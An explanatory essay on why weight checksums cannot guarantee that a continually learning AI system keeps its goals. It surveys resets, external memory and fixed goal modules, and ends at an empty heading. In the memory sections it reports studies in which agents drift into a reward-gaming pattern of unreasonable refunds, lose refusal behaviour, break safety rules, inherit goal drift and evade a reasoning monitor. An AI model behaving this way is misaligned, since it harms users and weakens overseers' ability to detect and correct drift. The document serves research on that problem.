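# Checksums for neural network weights and the preservation of goals in systems that keep learning

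## What a checksum guarantees and what learning changes

A checksum, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. If any bit of the file changes, the string almost certainly changes too. Software publishers post hashes so users can confirm that a download arrived intact. The same check works on a neural network, the kind of program behind most current artificial intelligence, because what a network has learned is stored in a file as numbers called weights. Anyone with the file can copy it, use the hash to confirm that the copy is exact, and load it years later to get the same network back.

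That exactness interests people who ask whether an AI system could keep its goals for a very long time. A goal here means what a system systematically steers towards across situations, as distinct from what it knows or can do. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, bases part of its case for extremely long-lived institutions on the fact that digital minds can be copied perfectly. But an agent that learns from experience has to change its weights, so its hash is expected to change the first time it learns something. The new hash doesn't show whether the agent's goals have changed too. An unintended change in a system's goals through its own learning is called goal drift.

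### Weights, gradient steps and distributed encoding

A network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function returns the sum itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. Here is about the smallest network that can carry the argument, with one input x, two such units in the middle ("hidden" units) and one output:

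f(x) = a₁ · max(0, w₁x) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x)

The network has four weights. If w₁ = 1, a₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and a₂ = −0.5, an input of 1 gives an output of 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. A large language model has billions of weights in many layers, but each is a number like these.

Training adjusts the weights through small repeated corrections called gradient steps. Suppose the right answer for an input of 1 is 0.6, so the output of 0.5 falls short by 0.1. For each weight, the training program works out how fast the output would rise if that weight alone rose a little. These rates are 2 for w₁, 1 for a₁, −0.5 for w₂ and 3 for a₂. The program then moves each weight by its rate times the shortfall times a small constant, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, w₁ goes to 1.0002, a₁ to 2.0001, w₂ to 2.99995 and a₂ to −0.4997. The output for 1 is now 0.501425, slightly closer to the target. Training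 repeats this an enormous number of times with different examples, and fine-tuning continues the process on an already trained network with new data.

The lesson in that step concerned a single input, but it changed all four weights. It also changed the output for an input of 2, from 1 to 1.00285, although the lesson had nothing to do with 2. This is a small example of distributed encoding, in which each item is stored across many weights and each weight helps store many items. A spreadsheet stores each entry in its own cell, so correcting one cell doesn't change the others.

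Preserving a network's goals would be mostly routine if they were stored separately from everything else it learns. Forethought allows for that possibility, for instance with a goal written out as an explicit formula. It also points out that humans, the one available example of general intelligence, seem to hold their values as a distributed mix of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AI systems turn out the same way, it is hard to be confident that new experience would never shift their values. This argument relies on an analogy with people, and it leaves open whether a trained network has goal-relevant weights (a set of weights whose change would alter the system's goals) that can be told apart from the rest.

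### How a hash detects an error and copies repair it

The weights in a file are strings of bits, usually 16 or fewer per weight in a deployed model. A cryptographic hash function turns the whole file, whatever its length, into a digest of fixed length. The US standard for such functions, NIST's *FIPS 180-4*, covers digests of 160 to 512 bits. It states that any change to the input will very probably change the digest, and that finding two inputs with the same digest is computationally infeasible. With SHA-256, the usual choice, a random error has roughly one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of leaving the digest unchanged, so in practice a matching digest means that the file has not changed.

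A mismatch carries much less information. It reveals neither where the error lies nor what the right value was, so repair needs redundancy, and the simplest form of redundancy is to keep three copies and take a majority vote on every bit. John von Neumann worked this out in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*, for machines with unreliable parts. Let p be the chance that a given bit is wrong in any one copy. The vote goes wrong in two ways. Exactly two copies can be wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), since there are three ways to choose the pair. Or all three can be wrong, with probability p³. The sum is

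3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a million, the first term is three in a trillion and the second is negligible. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each has 1.6 trillion bits, so a single copy would contain about 1.6 million wrong bits and the voted version about five. Using five copies lowers the error rate to about 10p³, which leaves roughly a one in 60,000 chance that any bit of the voted model is wrong.

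The vote has to happen before errors pile up. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived the same formula in terms of success rather than failure, and noted that triplication makes things worse once a single unit is more likely than not to have failed. Von Neumann's lectures have the companion result for memory: a bit that flips with a small fixed probability in each period, and that nobody repairs, tends towards a coin toss. Put numbers on it. If p is one in a million per year, an unattended bit has only about a 57 per cent chance of being right after a million years. With three copies and a vote every year, the chance that it is wrong after the same million years is about three in a million. (The voting circuit can fail too, and the result is never more reliable than the last component in the chain. A voter that errs once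 in a billion votes limits the whole arrangement to about one error in a billion.)

Someone who holds a trusted hash for each block of the file can repair a block from one intact copy, without the vote. Error-correcting codes need even less storage, because they add a few check bits instead of whole copies. Forethought notes that for long messages, these codes can in theory make the error rate as low as one likes with a constant factor of extra storage.

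Majority voting among three copies works this well only if the values are discrete and the errors are independent. A bit is either 0 or 1, so a vote can restore it exactly. Three slightly different voltages in an analogue machine have no majority, so small errors accumulate. Nearly all AI systems run on digital hardware, so the first condition holds today. The second can fail when a fire, a bad software update, or an intruder with access to every site affects all three copies at once. If one error in a hundred comes from such a shared cause, the combined error rate is about one in a hundred million instead of three in a trillion. Keeping the copies far apart helps against fires but does little against an intruder who can reach them all.

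Von Neumann attached another condition to the improved formula, that the three lines should always be in the same state when everything works properly. Copies of a stored file meet this condition trivially, but three copies of an agent that learn from different experiences break it without any malfunction. The same weight might be 3.0001 in the first copy, 2.9998 in the second and 3.0003 in the third, with no original value among them for a vote to recover.

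### Signing and verification in practice

Model publishers have begun using hashes to detect changes to model files. A digital signature ties a hash to its publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format chosen by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The format lists every file in a model's bundle (weights, configuration, and the tokenizer that splits text into pieces) with its hash, and a single signature covers the whole list. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports an experiment on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing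 site, in which a prototype signed models automatically at upload.

A valid signature shows that the file is the one the key holder signed, but not what the model does. Often it does not cover the file people run, because many users run a quantized model, a compressed version with fewer bits per weight, usually made by a third party. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in one popular quantized format and found none that recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file bit for bit. The obstacle was mostly missing build details. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied a compiler setting and the number of bits used for each part of the model, and were then able to reproduce seven of eight published files exactly on ordinary PC hardware.

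### Errors that no alarm reports

Faults in stored weights vary widely in effect. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, flipping the lowest bit of a number's exponent doubles or halves the number, while flipping the highest multiplies or divides it by 2¹²⁸. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports on random bit flips in a small language model, OPT-125M, at a rate of three in ten thousand. The model occasionally collapsed, and by replaying the faults one at a time, the researchers found single bits that could cause the collapse alone. Error-correcting memory often repairs single flips, but double flips are harder to repair. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), the model Phi averaged 63.97 across 13 benchmarks with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.92 with two. A hash of the stored file would detect all of these faults, whether or not they harmed the model.

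Computation is the weak point, because hardware can produce a wrong result without raising an alarm, a fault called silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one such fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the older kind of random bit flip, and attributes the increase to denser chips. Google estimated that silent data corruption would affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Memory checks don't catch these errors when the processor produces a wrong number, because the memory stores that number correctly.

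Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, took 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for silent data corruption, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained identical models on both. During initial training, the loss, the measure of error that engineers monitor, was nearly identical on the faulty and healthy machines, while the weights on the faulty machines moved steadily away from the correct ones. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on question answering, most of the faulty machines produced models about as good as those from the healthy machines. On one faulty machine, however, the loss spiked near the end of a run, and the resulting model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 90.79 per cent. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected faults and found that the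 size of the immediate disturbance poorly predicts the lasting damage. Errors in the queries and keys, which set how strongly each word draws on the others, barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest deviation at the end.

A hash taken after a faulty training step matches the faulty weights, so every later check against it will pass. Running the step twice on different machines and comparing the results can reveal the fault. This works because training can be made deterministic. In the study by Ma and colleagues, all of the healthy machines gave exactly the same results for the same computation, and the team recommends a spare "shadow" copy that recomputes part of each step. Checksums can therefore be extended to learning if the work is duplicated. A match then shows that the new weights are the ones the training procedure yields from the given data, but training that is computed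 correctly can still change the system's goals.

### Why a hash tests the wrong property for a learner

The file for the earlier network with two hidden units might list its weights in the order w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂. Swapping the units changes the order to w₂, a₂, w₁, a₁, and the file's hash changes completely. The network still computes the same function, because its output is a sum of two terms and their order doesn't matter. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) describes the general case, in which the units of a hidden layer are reordered and the outgoing weights are reordered to match, so the second reordering undoes the first. A layer of a thousand units has 1,000! arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits, and they all compute the same function.

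Rescaling can also change the file without changing the output. With the kind of unit used here, doubling w₁ and halving a₁ does this. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that the output stays the same when w₁ is multiplied by any positive factor and a₁ is divided by it.

We can compare the swap and the earlier gradient step with a third change, setting a₂ to −0.7, which lowers the score for an input of 1 from 0.5 to −0.1. If a simple robot approaches whatever the network scores above zero and avoids whatever it scores below zero, it will now avoid an input it used to approach. To the extent that so small a machine has a goal, this change has reversed it.

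| Change | w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂ | Hash | Output for x = 1 | Distance from the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, −0.5 | original | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swap the two units | 3, −0.5, 1, 2 | different | 0.5 | 4.53 |
| One gradient step | 1.0002, 2.0001, 2.99995, −0.4997 | different | 0.501425 | 0.0004 |
| Set a₂ to −0.7 | 1, 2, 3, −0.7 | different | −0.1 | 0.2 |

A checksum mismatch looks the same whether a change to the weights does nothing to the system's behavior, teaches it something small and useful, or reverses its goals. Cryptographers design hash functions so that even the smallest edit produces a digest that looks unrelated to the old one. Comparing the two digests therefore shows that the weights changed, but not how much or in what way.

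Sorting the units into a standard order before hashing would handle the swap, and a similar convention would handle rescaling, but neither would help with the gradient step, which changes the function. A more natural fix is a tolerance that accepts new weights if they are close enough to the old ones, but the last column of the table shows that the harmless swap moves the weights more than twenty times as far as the reversal does. Even with swaps ruled out, a tolerance only helps if a small move in the weights guarantees a small change in whatever one cares about, and nobody has shown that for a goal.

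Full-sized models behave much like the toy. Liu and Tsai quantized the same source file under two compiler settings that round differently. The resulting files had different bytes but predicted text equally well, with perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) of 10.750 and 10.744, a gap within the noise. In another case, two builds stored blocks of zeros under different codes, so the bytes differed even though the numbers were exactly equal. Liu and Tsai also tested a kind of tolerance, using a statistic meant to distinguish harmless rounding differences from tampering. It detected tampering spread evenly over the weights once there was enough of it, but missed an edit aimed at one chosen part of the model. They recommended exact reproduction instead, which works for a file that is meant to stay fixed but not for one that is meant to change.

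### Four views on keeping a goal while learning

Hashing and copying guarantee, about as strongly as engineering can, that a file is unchanged. A system that keeps learning needs assurance that a property of its behaviour will persist while the file changes. The evidence on whether the part that carries the goal can be held fixed while the rest learns is fairly indirect. Most of the relevant experiments measure refusal behaviour, a language model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, which is a rough stand-in for values and weak evidence of the goals a system ultimately pursues.

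There are four main views on what to do.

- Exact copies and resets are enough: let the working system learn for a while, then return to a reference copy, a stored and hash-verified earlier version, or consult that copy when a decision is important.
- The goal should sit in a separate module that learning never touches, while the rest of the system learns how to pursue it.
- The goal-relevant weights can be found inside an ordinary network and frozen, that is, barred from changing during learning, while the others stay plastic, or free to change.
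- Any weight may move, provided that training and testing hold the behaviour that expresses the goal constant.

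## The view that exact copies and resets are enough

The simplest way to stop a learning system from drifting is to limit how long it learns. An operator keeps a reference copy of the network and checks its hash. A working copy runs for a day or a week, and then the operator deletes it and starts another from the original. This erases everything the working copy learned, including any change in its goal. The operator doesn't need to know which weights carry the goal, because the reset restores all of them.

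Forethought works this argument out at length for institutions run by AI systems, but most of the steps apply just as well to a single system.

### A goal stored as a whole mind

Anyone who wants to preserve a goal has to record it in some form, and written rules leave a lot out. Forethought points out that we can't tell what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise, because they didn't record enough of their views. A stored mind could answer such questions. Forethought imagines an AI system that, before it goes into storage, spends a long time learning what people mean by a concept they care about, going through edge cases with them.

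Storage is the easy part of the plan, because hashes, spare copies and error correction keep the file exact for as long as somebody maintains them. Forethought considers this part of its case solid. But an exact copy also preserves every flaw in the original, so the plan only makes sense if the original system had the right goal. Forethought expects that people could build such a system given enough time and effort, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to yet.

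Forethought also concedes that error correction can't protect goals that are mixed up with the rest of what a system learns. Error correction guarantees that data stay as written and that programs run as written, but it doesn't prevent unpredictable changes that come from processing data correctly. Goals that refer to other concepts, as most do, seem especially hard to preserve in Forethought's view, because a system told to protect people could end up with a different goal just by revising its idea of what a person is.

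### What a reset achieves

In response, Forethought proposes giving the most power to the systems that have changed least. If a task needs little background, the system doing it can return to a well-tested state very often, which leaves less time for its goals to drift. Frequent resets also make testing easier, because a system that never runs for more than an hour only needs tests that cover an hour of input.

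Suppose, for illustration, that each day of learning carries a one in 10,000 chance of changing the working copy's goal. After 30 years without a reset, the chance that the goal has changed at least once is about two in three. With weekly resets, the chance that the copy in service has a changed goal is never more than about seven in 10,000. Over the same 30 years, though, we should still expect about one week in which a copy's goal changes. Resets keep a change from lasting but don't make it less likely to happen, so they help most where a week with a changed goal is survivable.

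The calculation assumes that drift is random. If a particular kind of experience reliably shifts the goal, every fresh copy that has the experience will shift the same way, and the operator will see the same failure week after week. Forethought also suggests taking a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds, but only as a remedy for drift that is effectively random. If most of the copies have drifted in the same direction, they will outvote the rest.

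The view also depends partly on the system being "well-tested". Forethought admits that testers can't produce every input. Some are so long that simulating them takes a lot of computation, and others are hard to produce but easy to recognise, such as the factors of a very large number. A system that behaves badly only on inputs like these would pass its tests, and each reset would restore the bad behaviour.

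(Forethought adds that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if anyone did this to human minds, and that AI systems might matter morally as well. It leaves the question there.)

### A fresh original as judge

For work that can't be restarted every hour, Forethought separates the system that does the work from the system that judges it. The worker keeps its experience. When a decision is important or unclear, the operator starts a fresh copy of the stored original, describes the situation and asks for a ruling. This copy has done no earlier work that could have made it drift, and it needs only the information relevant to the case.

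If the world has changed a lot since the original went into storage, the judge still has to learn many new facts before it can understand the question, and learning them could change its values or leave it unsure how they apply. Two fair summaries of a complicated situation can also lead to different rulings. Forethought proposes starting many copies, giving each a different summary with the evidence in a different order, and letting them compare conclusions. It says this would reduce the arbitrariness but not remove all of it. Starting from an exact copy doesn't solve the separate problem of telling drift from a sensible response to new facts.

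Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a determined institution could eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. But it is less certain about this than about storage, because it has no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift.

### Frozen weights and a growing memory

Most deployed language models already meet the main condition of this view, because their weights stay fixed after release and every conversation starts from the same file. Developers who want such a model to learn on the job often give it an external memory of notes that it can search and add to. What the model learns is stored as text outside the weights, so the hash of the weights matches indefinitely.

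In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how far this can go. They tested Spark, a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company, on a simulated bank's customer service desk. The agent had to work out the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and a task counted as solved only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. The agent tried each of the 97 tasks four times, with a freshly simulated conversation each time.

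The agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they could search the documents but remembered nothing between attempts. In the second, they learned after each attempt only whether they had succeeded, and wrote themselves a note. In the third, they also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Each note was a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that". The agents could save notes only after a conversation ended, which prevented them from storing confident mistakes made midway.

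| Model and condition | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, told only whether it succeeded | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, given corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large, reading Claude's notes | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
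| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 |

On the first attempt, when the memory was empty or nearly empty, Mistral Large did about equally well under all three conditions. With corrections, it solved 23 tasks on the fourth attempt, up from nine on the first. But after solving a task with corrections, it solved the same task again on the next attempt only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent when it had learned only from its own successes and failures.

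The rows in which one model reads the other's notes matter most for preserving goals. Mistral Large did better with Claude's notes than with its own, so a good part of the skill was in the notes, where any capable model could use it. That skill would remain even if an operator restored the network from its reference copy every night.

The result is limited because the team ran each condition once, on one kind of work, with feedback that was always correct and tasks that recurred four times. Tablan and colleagues say they did not measure whether the notes help with unfamiliar kinds of task. They also measured only success at the bank's tasks, which is weak evidence of whether the agents' goals stayed the same.

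### The case for never freezing

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that freezing a deployed system is a mistake in reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts itself to earn a numerical reward. The usual practice, which they call "train-then-fix", is to train the system, freeze it, and retrain it when performance gets too poor. They think a deployed system should keep learning whenever it still receives a trustworthy reward signal and its surroundings are too complex for it to have mastered in advance. They exempt cases such as checkers, where a program has provably solved the game and has nothing left to learn.

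Their argument rests on four kinds of change that continue after deployment:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings. A recommender that keeps suggesting one sort of video changes what its users like.
- The surroundings also change by themselves, through seasons, worn parts, markets and new regulations.
- The goal changes, because the people in charge revise their priorities or add safety rules, and the reward changes with them.
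- Situations come up that no finite training could have included.

Behdin and colleagues illustrated the problem of changing surroundings with a small simulation in which a system had to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there while rust built up in the hinge. One version kept learning throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, they took a snapshot of it and ran the snapshot without further learning. The later snapshots did as well as the learning version when the hinge stayed clean, but fell behind when it rusted because they had never learned the stronger pushes that a stiff hinge needs. The pattern held across 30 runs.

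The commercial examples are larger. Cursor retrains Tab, its tool for suggesting code, on programmers' reactions every one and a half to two hours. After one update, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers and riders keep learning, and credits it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

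Three of the four kinds of change concern facts and skills, and someone who wants to preserve a goal can accept all three. But the fourth is a change in the goal itself. Behdin and colleagues want the system to follow its designers when they change their minds, whereas a reference copy is meant to keep the goal fixed. Designers who reset to exact copies can still change the goal, but only deliberately, by replacing the copy.

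Behdin and colleagues expect the objection that a frozen system is safer because people can test it thoroughly before release. They answer that the world keeps changing, so a frozen system either becomes less safe as it ages or needs human intervention, which has its own risks. This is a good argument against trusting an old set of skills, but it doesn't show that a system that keeps learning will keep its goals, and the cases they describe measure performance. They also recommend keeping a fallback version to switch to if the learner behaves unexpectedly, which is close to what Forethought does with a reference copy. They accept that frozen models learning from the text they are given could count as continual learning in principle, but leave open whether a limited amount of text can support enough of it.

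### What a reset throws away

One objection to resets is that the system forgets what it has learned. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares an AI agent without lasting memory to a person with severe amnesia, who would struggle to do most knowledge work. He expects developers to build agents that can learn on the job because they would have a large economic advantage. Forethought agrees that systems can't act competently if every one of them is constantly reset.

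One reply is to build the skill into the reference copy. For each fact or skill that a job requires, Forethought suggests experimenting to find the smallest change to a trusted system that would supply it, then testing the changed system thoroughly. This keeps the amount of unexamined learning small. But the new reference copy has new weights and a new hash, so the operator has to rely on the tests for assurance that its goal is unchanged. Repeating this for a thousand skills would also mean making a thousand changes to a network that was supposed to stay the same.

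Forethought also suggests letting the experienced system keep working under supervision. Copies that spend much less time on the research problem would have to approve each insight or design it produces. The copies may not be able to tell whether every step is right, but Forethought thinks they could at least block the catastrophic ones. How well this works depends on how far the system's work has moved beyond what the copies can follow.

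An external memory is a neater way to have both skill and resets, at least for skills that can be written down as rules. The banking study is decent evidence that it works for such skills. The study doesn't show whether notes could replace a controller's slow adjustment to a rusting hinge, and an agent that has to look up everything it knows will depend heavily on finding the right note at the right time.

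### The same hash and different conduct

Keeping the weights fixed also guarantees less than it seems to. What a language model does depends on its weights W and on everything in its input, which for an agent with a memory means the current request q and the notes m that it retrieves:

action = f(W, q, m)

(Most systems add some randomness when they generate text.) A hash of W shows that W hasn't changed, but if m changes, the same request can still lead to a different action. Changes to m improved the banking agents, but they could also make an agent go wrong. Herd argues more generally that models with memories will build up new beliefs and behaviours, so the goals they act on may change over time.

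Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether a coding agent's behaviour could change while its weights stayed the same. The agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it found. It had refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but refused only 54.4 per cent when given those strategies. Refusal is only a proxy for goals, and an agent whose notes are all about getting code to work may have become less careful without its goals changing. In either case, a hash of the weights would not detect the drop.

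The same team also followed a simulated customer service agent through 100 rounds of work. Its behaviour was steady until round 60 and then abruptly got much worse. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This one success was enough to change its behaviour, whereas safety declined gradually in the models that Shao and colleagues trained by changing their weights.

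The content of the notes matters. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that biased memories made every tested model use its tools noticeably worse, while neutral memories had little effect. Reading and conversation can also influence models. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted in 54.7 per cent of cases. After reading political texts, Grok 4's had shifted in 27.2 per cent. The shifts were smaller when the models did their own research online, between 1.7 and 10.8 per cent, although the actions they chose shifted by as much as 24.7 per cent.

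A newer paper, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), used three models as personal assistants and let each agent revise its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. Each agent had a twin that could revise nothing. The agents that revised themselves completed 47.2 per cent of the later tasks, against 35.7 per cent for the twins. They also broke a safety rule in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins never did. That contrast is exaggerated, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the twin stayed safe and the revised agent failed. The gap was smaller across all the candidate tasks from that search, where the revised agents failed in 32 per cent of attempts and the twins in 24 per cent.

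### Resetting or auditing the memory

The natural reply is to reset the memory as well. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment showing why a partial reset may not be enough. The experimenters edited an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. The agent's answers stayed nearly as far from its original answers as they had been before the restoration, though some of that distance may only reflect subjects mentioned in the memories. Clearing the memories too made the input byte-for-byte identical to the original, which removed the drift by construction.

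An operator can therefore regain the full guarantee by hashing the memory along with the weights and restoring both. But the agent kept its skills in the memory, so a full reset erases them. If the operator keeps the memory, its hash changes with every new note, whether the note is a useful fact about refunds or a bad lesson about them. A hash of the weights has the same problem when the agent learns by updating its weights.

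It has moved somewhere easier to correct, however. Notes are in plain language, so an operator can read them one at a time and delete the bad ones, which nobody can do with a lesson spread across billions of weights. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes periodically checking the working memory against a permanent record of what happened, so that repeated summarising doesn't slowly distort it. That would catch a false memory, but it would not have caught the refund, which did happen and did earn a high rating.

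In such a case, the operator needs to know how a note affects the agent's behavior as well as whether it is true. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a way to measure this effect by altering one aspect of a memory, running the agent on the same situation, and checking whether its next action changes. The memory's score is based on that change and its effects on safety and the task. Das and colleagues instead monitored the agent's written reasoning. Their monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs from one model and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did much worse when the fault was in a tool the agent had built, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool caused harm. One such tool hid private details only if the agent remembered to request it.

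Simpler measures help somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still well below the original rate.

This also matters for Forethought's freshly started judge, which has to read something before it can rule. The most relevant experiments test goals instead of refusals, although the experimenters assign the goal in the agent's instructions. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio with one assigned goal while messages pushed them towards another, and all the agents drifted to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, most of which kept to the goal of maximising profit for all 30 steps. The team then let an older model drift for 30 steps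 and gave its full history to a newer one, which had to continue from there. Several models that had been steady on their own continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

In another test, the team changed the assigned goal to its opposite halfway through and left the history in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The effect of an inherited history varied a good deal between models, and it also changed when the team used a simulated emergency room as the setting.

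The newer models in these tests were fresh copies that had not drifted, but some of them still picked up the drift from what they read. In Forethought's scheme, a judge would read several independent summaries instead of a raw transcript. That might help, because Arike and colleagues traced much of the drift to models continuing the pattern of earlier actions, which a summary could leave out. It would help less if the drifted worker wrote the summaries.

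## The view that the goal should sit in a separate fixed module

A reset erases what a system has learned because its skills and its goal are stored together. If the goal were stored separately, an operator could protect it and let the rest of the system keep learning. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's essay, discussed this possibility in a reply to a reader. He considered an AI system that could learn and improve itself without any drift in its values, as long as nobody modified its "values-file". For such a system, he wrote, there is a straightforward argument that people could preserve its goals by storing the file with enough redundancy and error correction. He added that this would make one section of the essay mostly irrelevant, and that he had mostly been picturing systems without such a clean division.

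A small file is also easier to protect than a whole network. At the error rate used earlier, a vote among three copies of a 100-billion-weight model still left about five wrong bits. The same vote among three copies of a one-megabyte values file would leave about a one in 40,000 chance of any wrong bit.

But a file can't act on its own, so another part of the system has to read it, work out what it implies for the situation at hand and choose what to do. Under this proposal that part keeps learning, so a lot depends on how it interacts with the fixed part. Yann LeCun has described one arrangement for machines, and Steven Byrnes has described a similar one that he thinks the brain uses.

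### An immutable cost beside a trainable critic

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which does not report a working system. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts how that state would change under different actions, and an actor proposes the actions. A cost module gives each state a number called its energy, low for good states and high for bad ones. The agent's objective is to stay in states with low average energy.

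The energy of a state s is the sum of two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired. It might be high when a robot overheats or runs short of power, and low when it stands upright or has human company. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

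To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states they would lead to, and the cost module adds up the energy of those states. The actor keeps adjusting the sequence to lower the total until it finds no more improvements, then carries out the first action or two and starts again.

Here is how the fixed part shapes the learned one. Take a delivery robot whose intrinsic cost is 10 when its battery is flat and 0 otherwise. It is at the far end of a long corridor with 30 per cent charge, so its intrinsic cost is 0, and its untrained critic predicts a later cost of 2. Ten minutes later the battery is flat. The robot's memory now holds the earlier state and the later cost, and the critic learns by shrinking the squared gap between prediction and outcome:

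(IC(later state) − TC(earlier state))² = (10 − 2)² = 64

One gradient step on the prediction, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises it from 2 to 3.6. If the robot's battery runs out after half of these visits, the prediction settles near 5, the average outcome. The planner will then tend to avoid that end of the corridor when the charge is low, even though the intrinsic cost of being there is still zero.

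LeCun prefers giving an agent a fixed objective to programming its behaviour directly, because a preset behaviour can fail when conditions change, while an agent with an objective can find another way to meet it. If somebody moves the charger, a robot programmed to turn left for it is stuck, but a robot with the objective of keeping its battery charged can look for it. This view appeals to people who want to preserve a goal because the agent's behaviour can change as needed while its objective stays the same.

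### A steering subsystem that trains the rest of the brain

In *Two Subsystems* (revised 2026), Steven Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part learns from scratch. He argues that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume does, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. He calls this part the learning subsystem. Its outputs are useless early in life and gradually become useful with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which runs instructions written in the genome, such as getting goosebumps when cold.

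The steering subsystem also sends training signals, especially reward, to the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, people and squirrels have vaguely similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but the algorithms end up doing different things because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards high social status.

Connecting a fixed part to a learned one is hard. Mice have an innate circuit that makes them run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird. The genome can't wire this escape response to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns how to represent what the mouse sees, and the genome contains no information about which neurons will end up representing birds. Byrnes thinks this is why the steering subsystem has its own, simpler visual system. But a simple sensor isn't enough for ideas such as debt or popularity.

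Byrnes proposes that the brain links its learning subsystem to its steering subsystem through hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes activity in the learning subsystem as input and learns to predict one steering signal. When a plan comes to mind, the predictors estimate how the steering subsystem will respond to it. The steering subsystem either accepts the estimate or overrides it using its own information, for instance about pain or hunger. If the response is good, the plan persists and guides action. If it is bad, another thought replaces the plan. The predictors then learn from the steering signals that actually arrive. They work roughly like LeCun's critic, but predict many signals at once.

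An article in the magazine *Asterisk* illustrates the theory with laughter. The innate rule may be something like "laugh when there are mild signs of danger but no serious threat", which covers tickling and peekaboo for a baby. As the child learns about people, the predictor for laughter starts to respond to social threats and confusions, and eventually to jokes. The rule could stay the same while the situations that trigger it change almost completely.

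The evidence for this picture is indirect. *Asterisk* describes a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we'd expect if those regions held many built-in instructions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings fit the idea of an elaborate innate teacher, but according to the article, nobody has come close to validating the theory's details, and the steering subsystem is somewhat plastic, though much less so than the cortex. The brain is therefore a poor precedent for a part that never changes, though it is a fairly good one for a small, mostly fixed part training a much larger one.

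### A fixed reward is not yet a fixed goal

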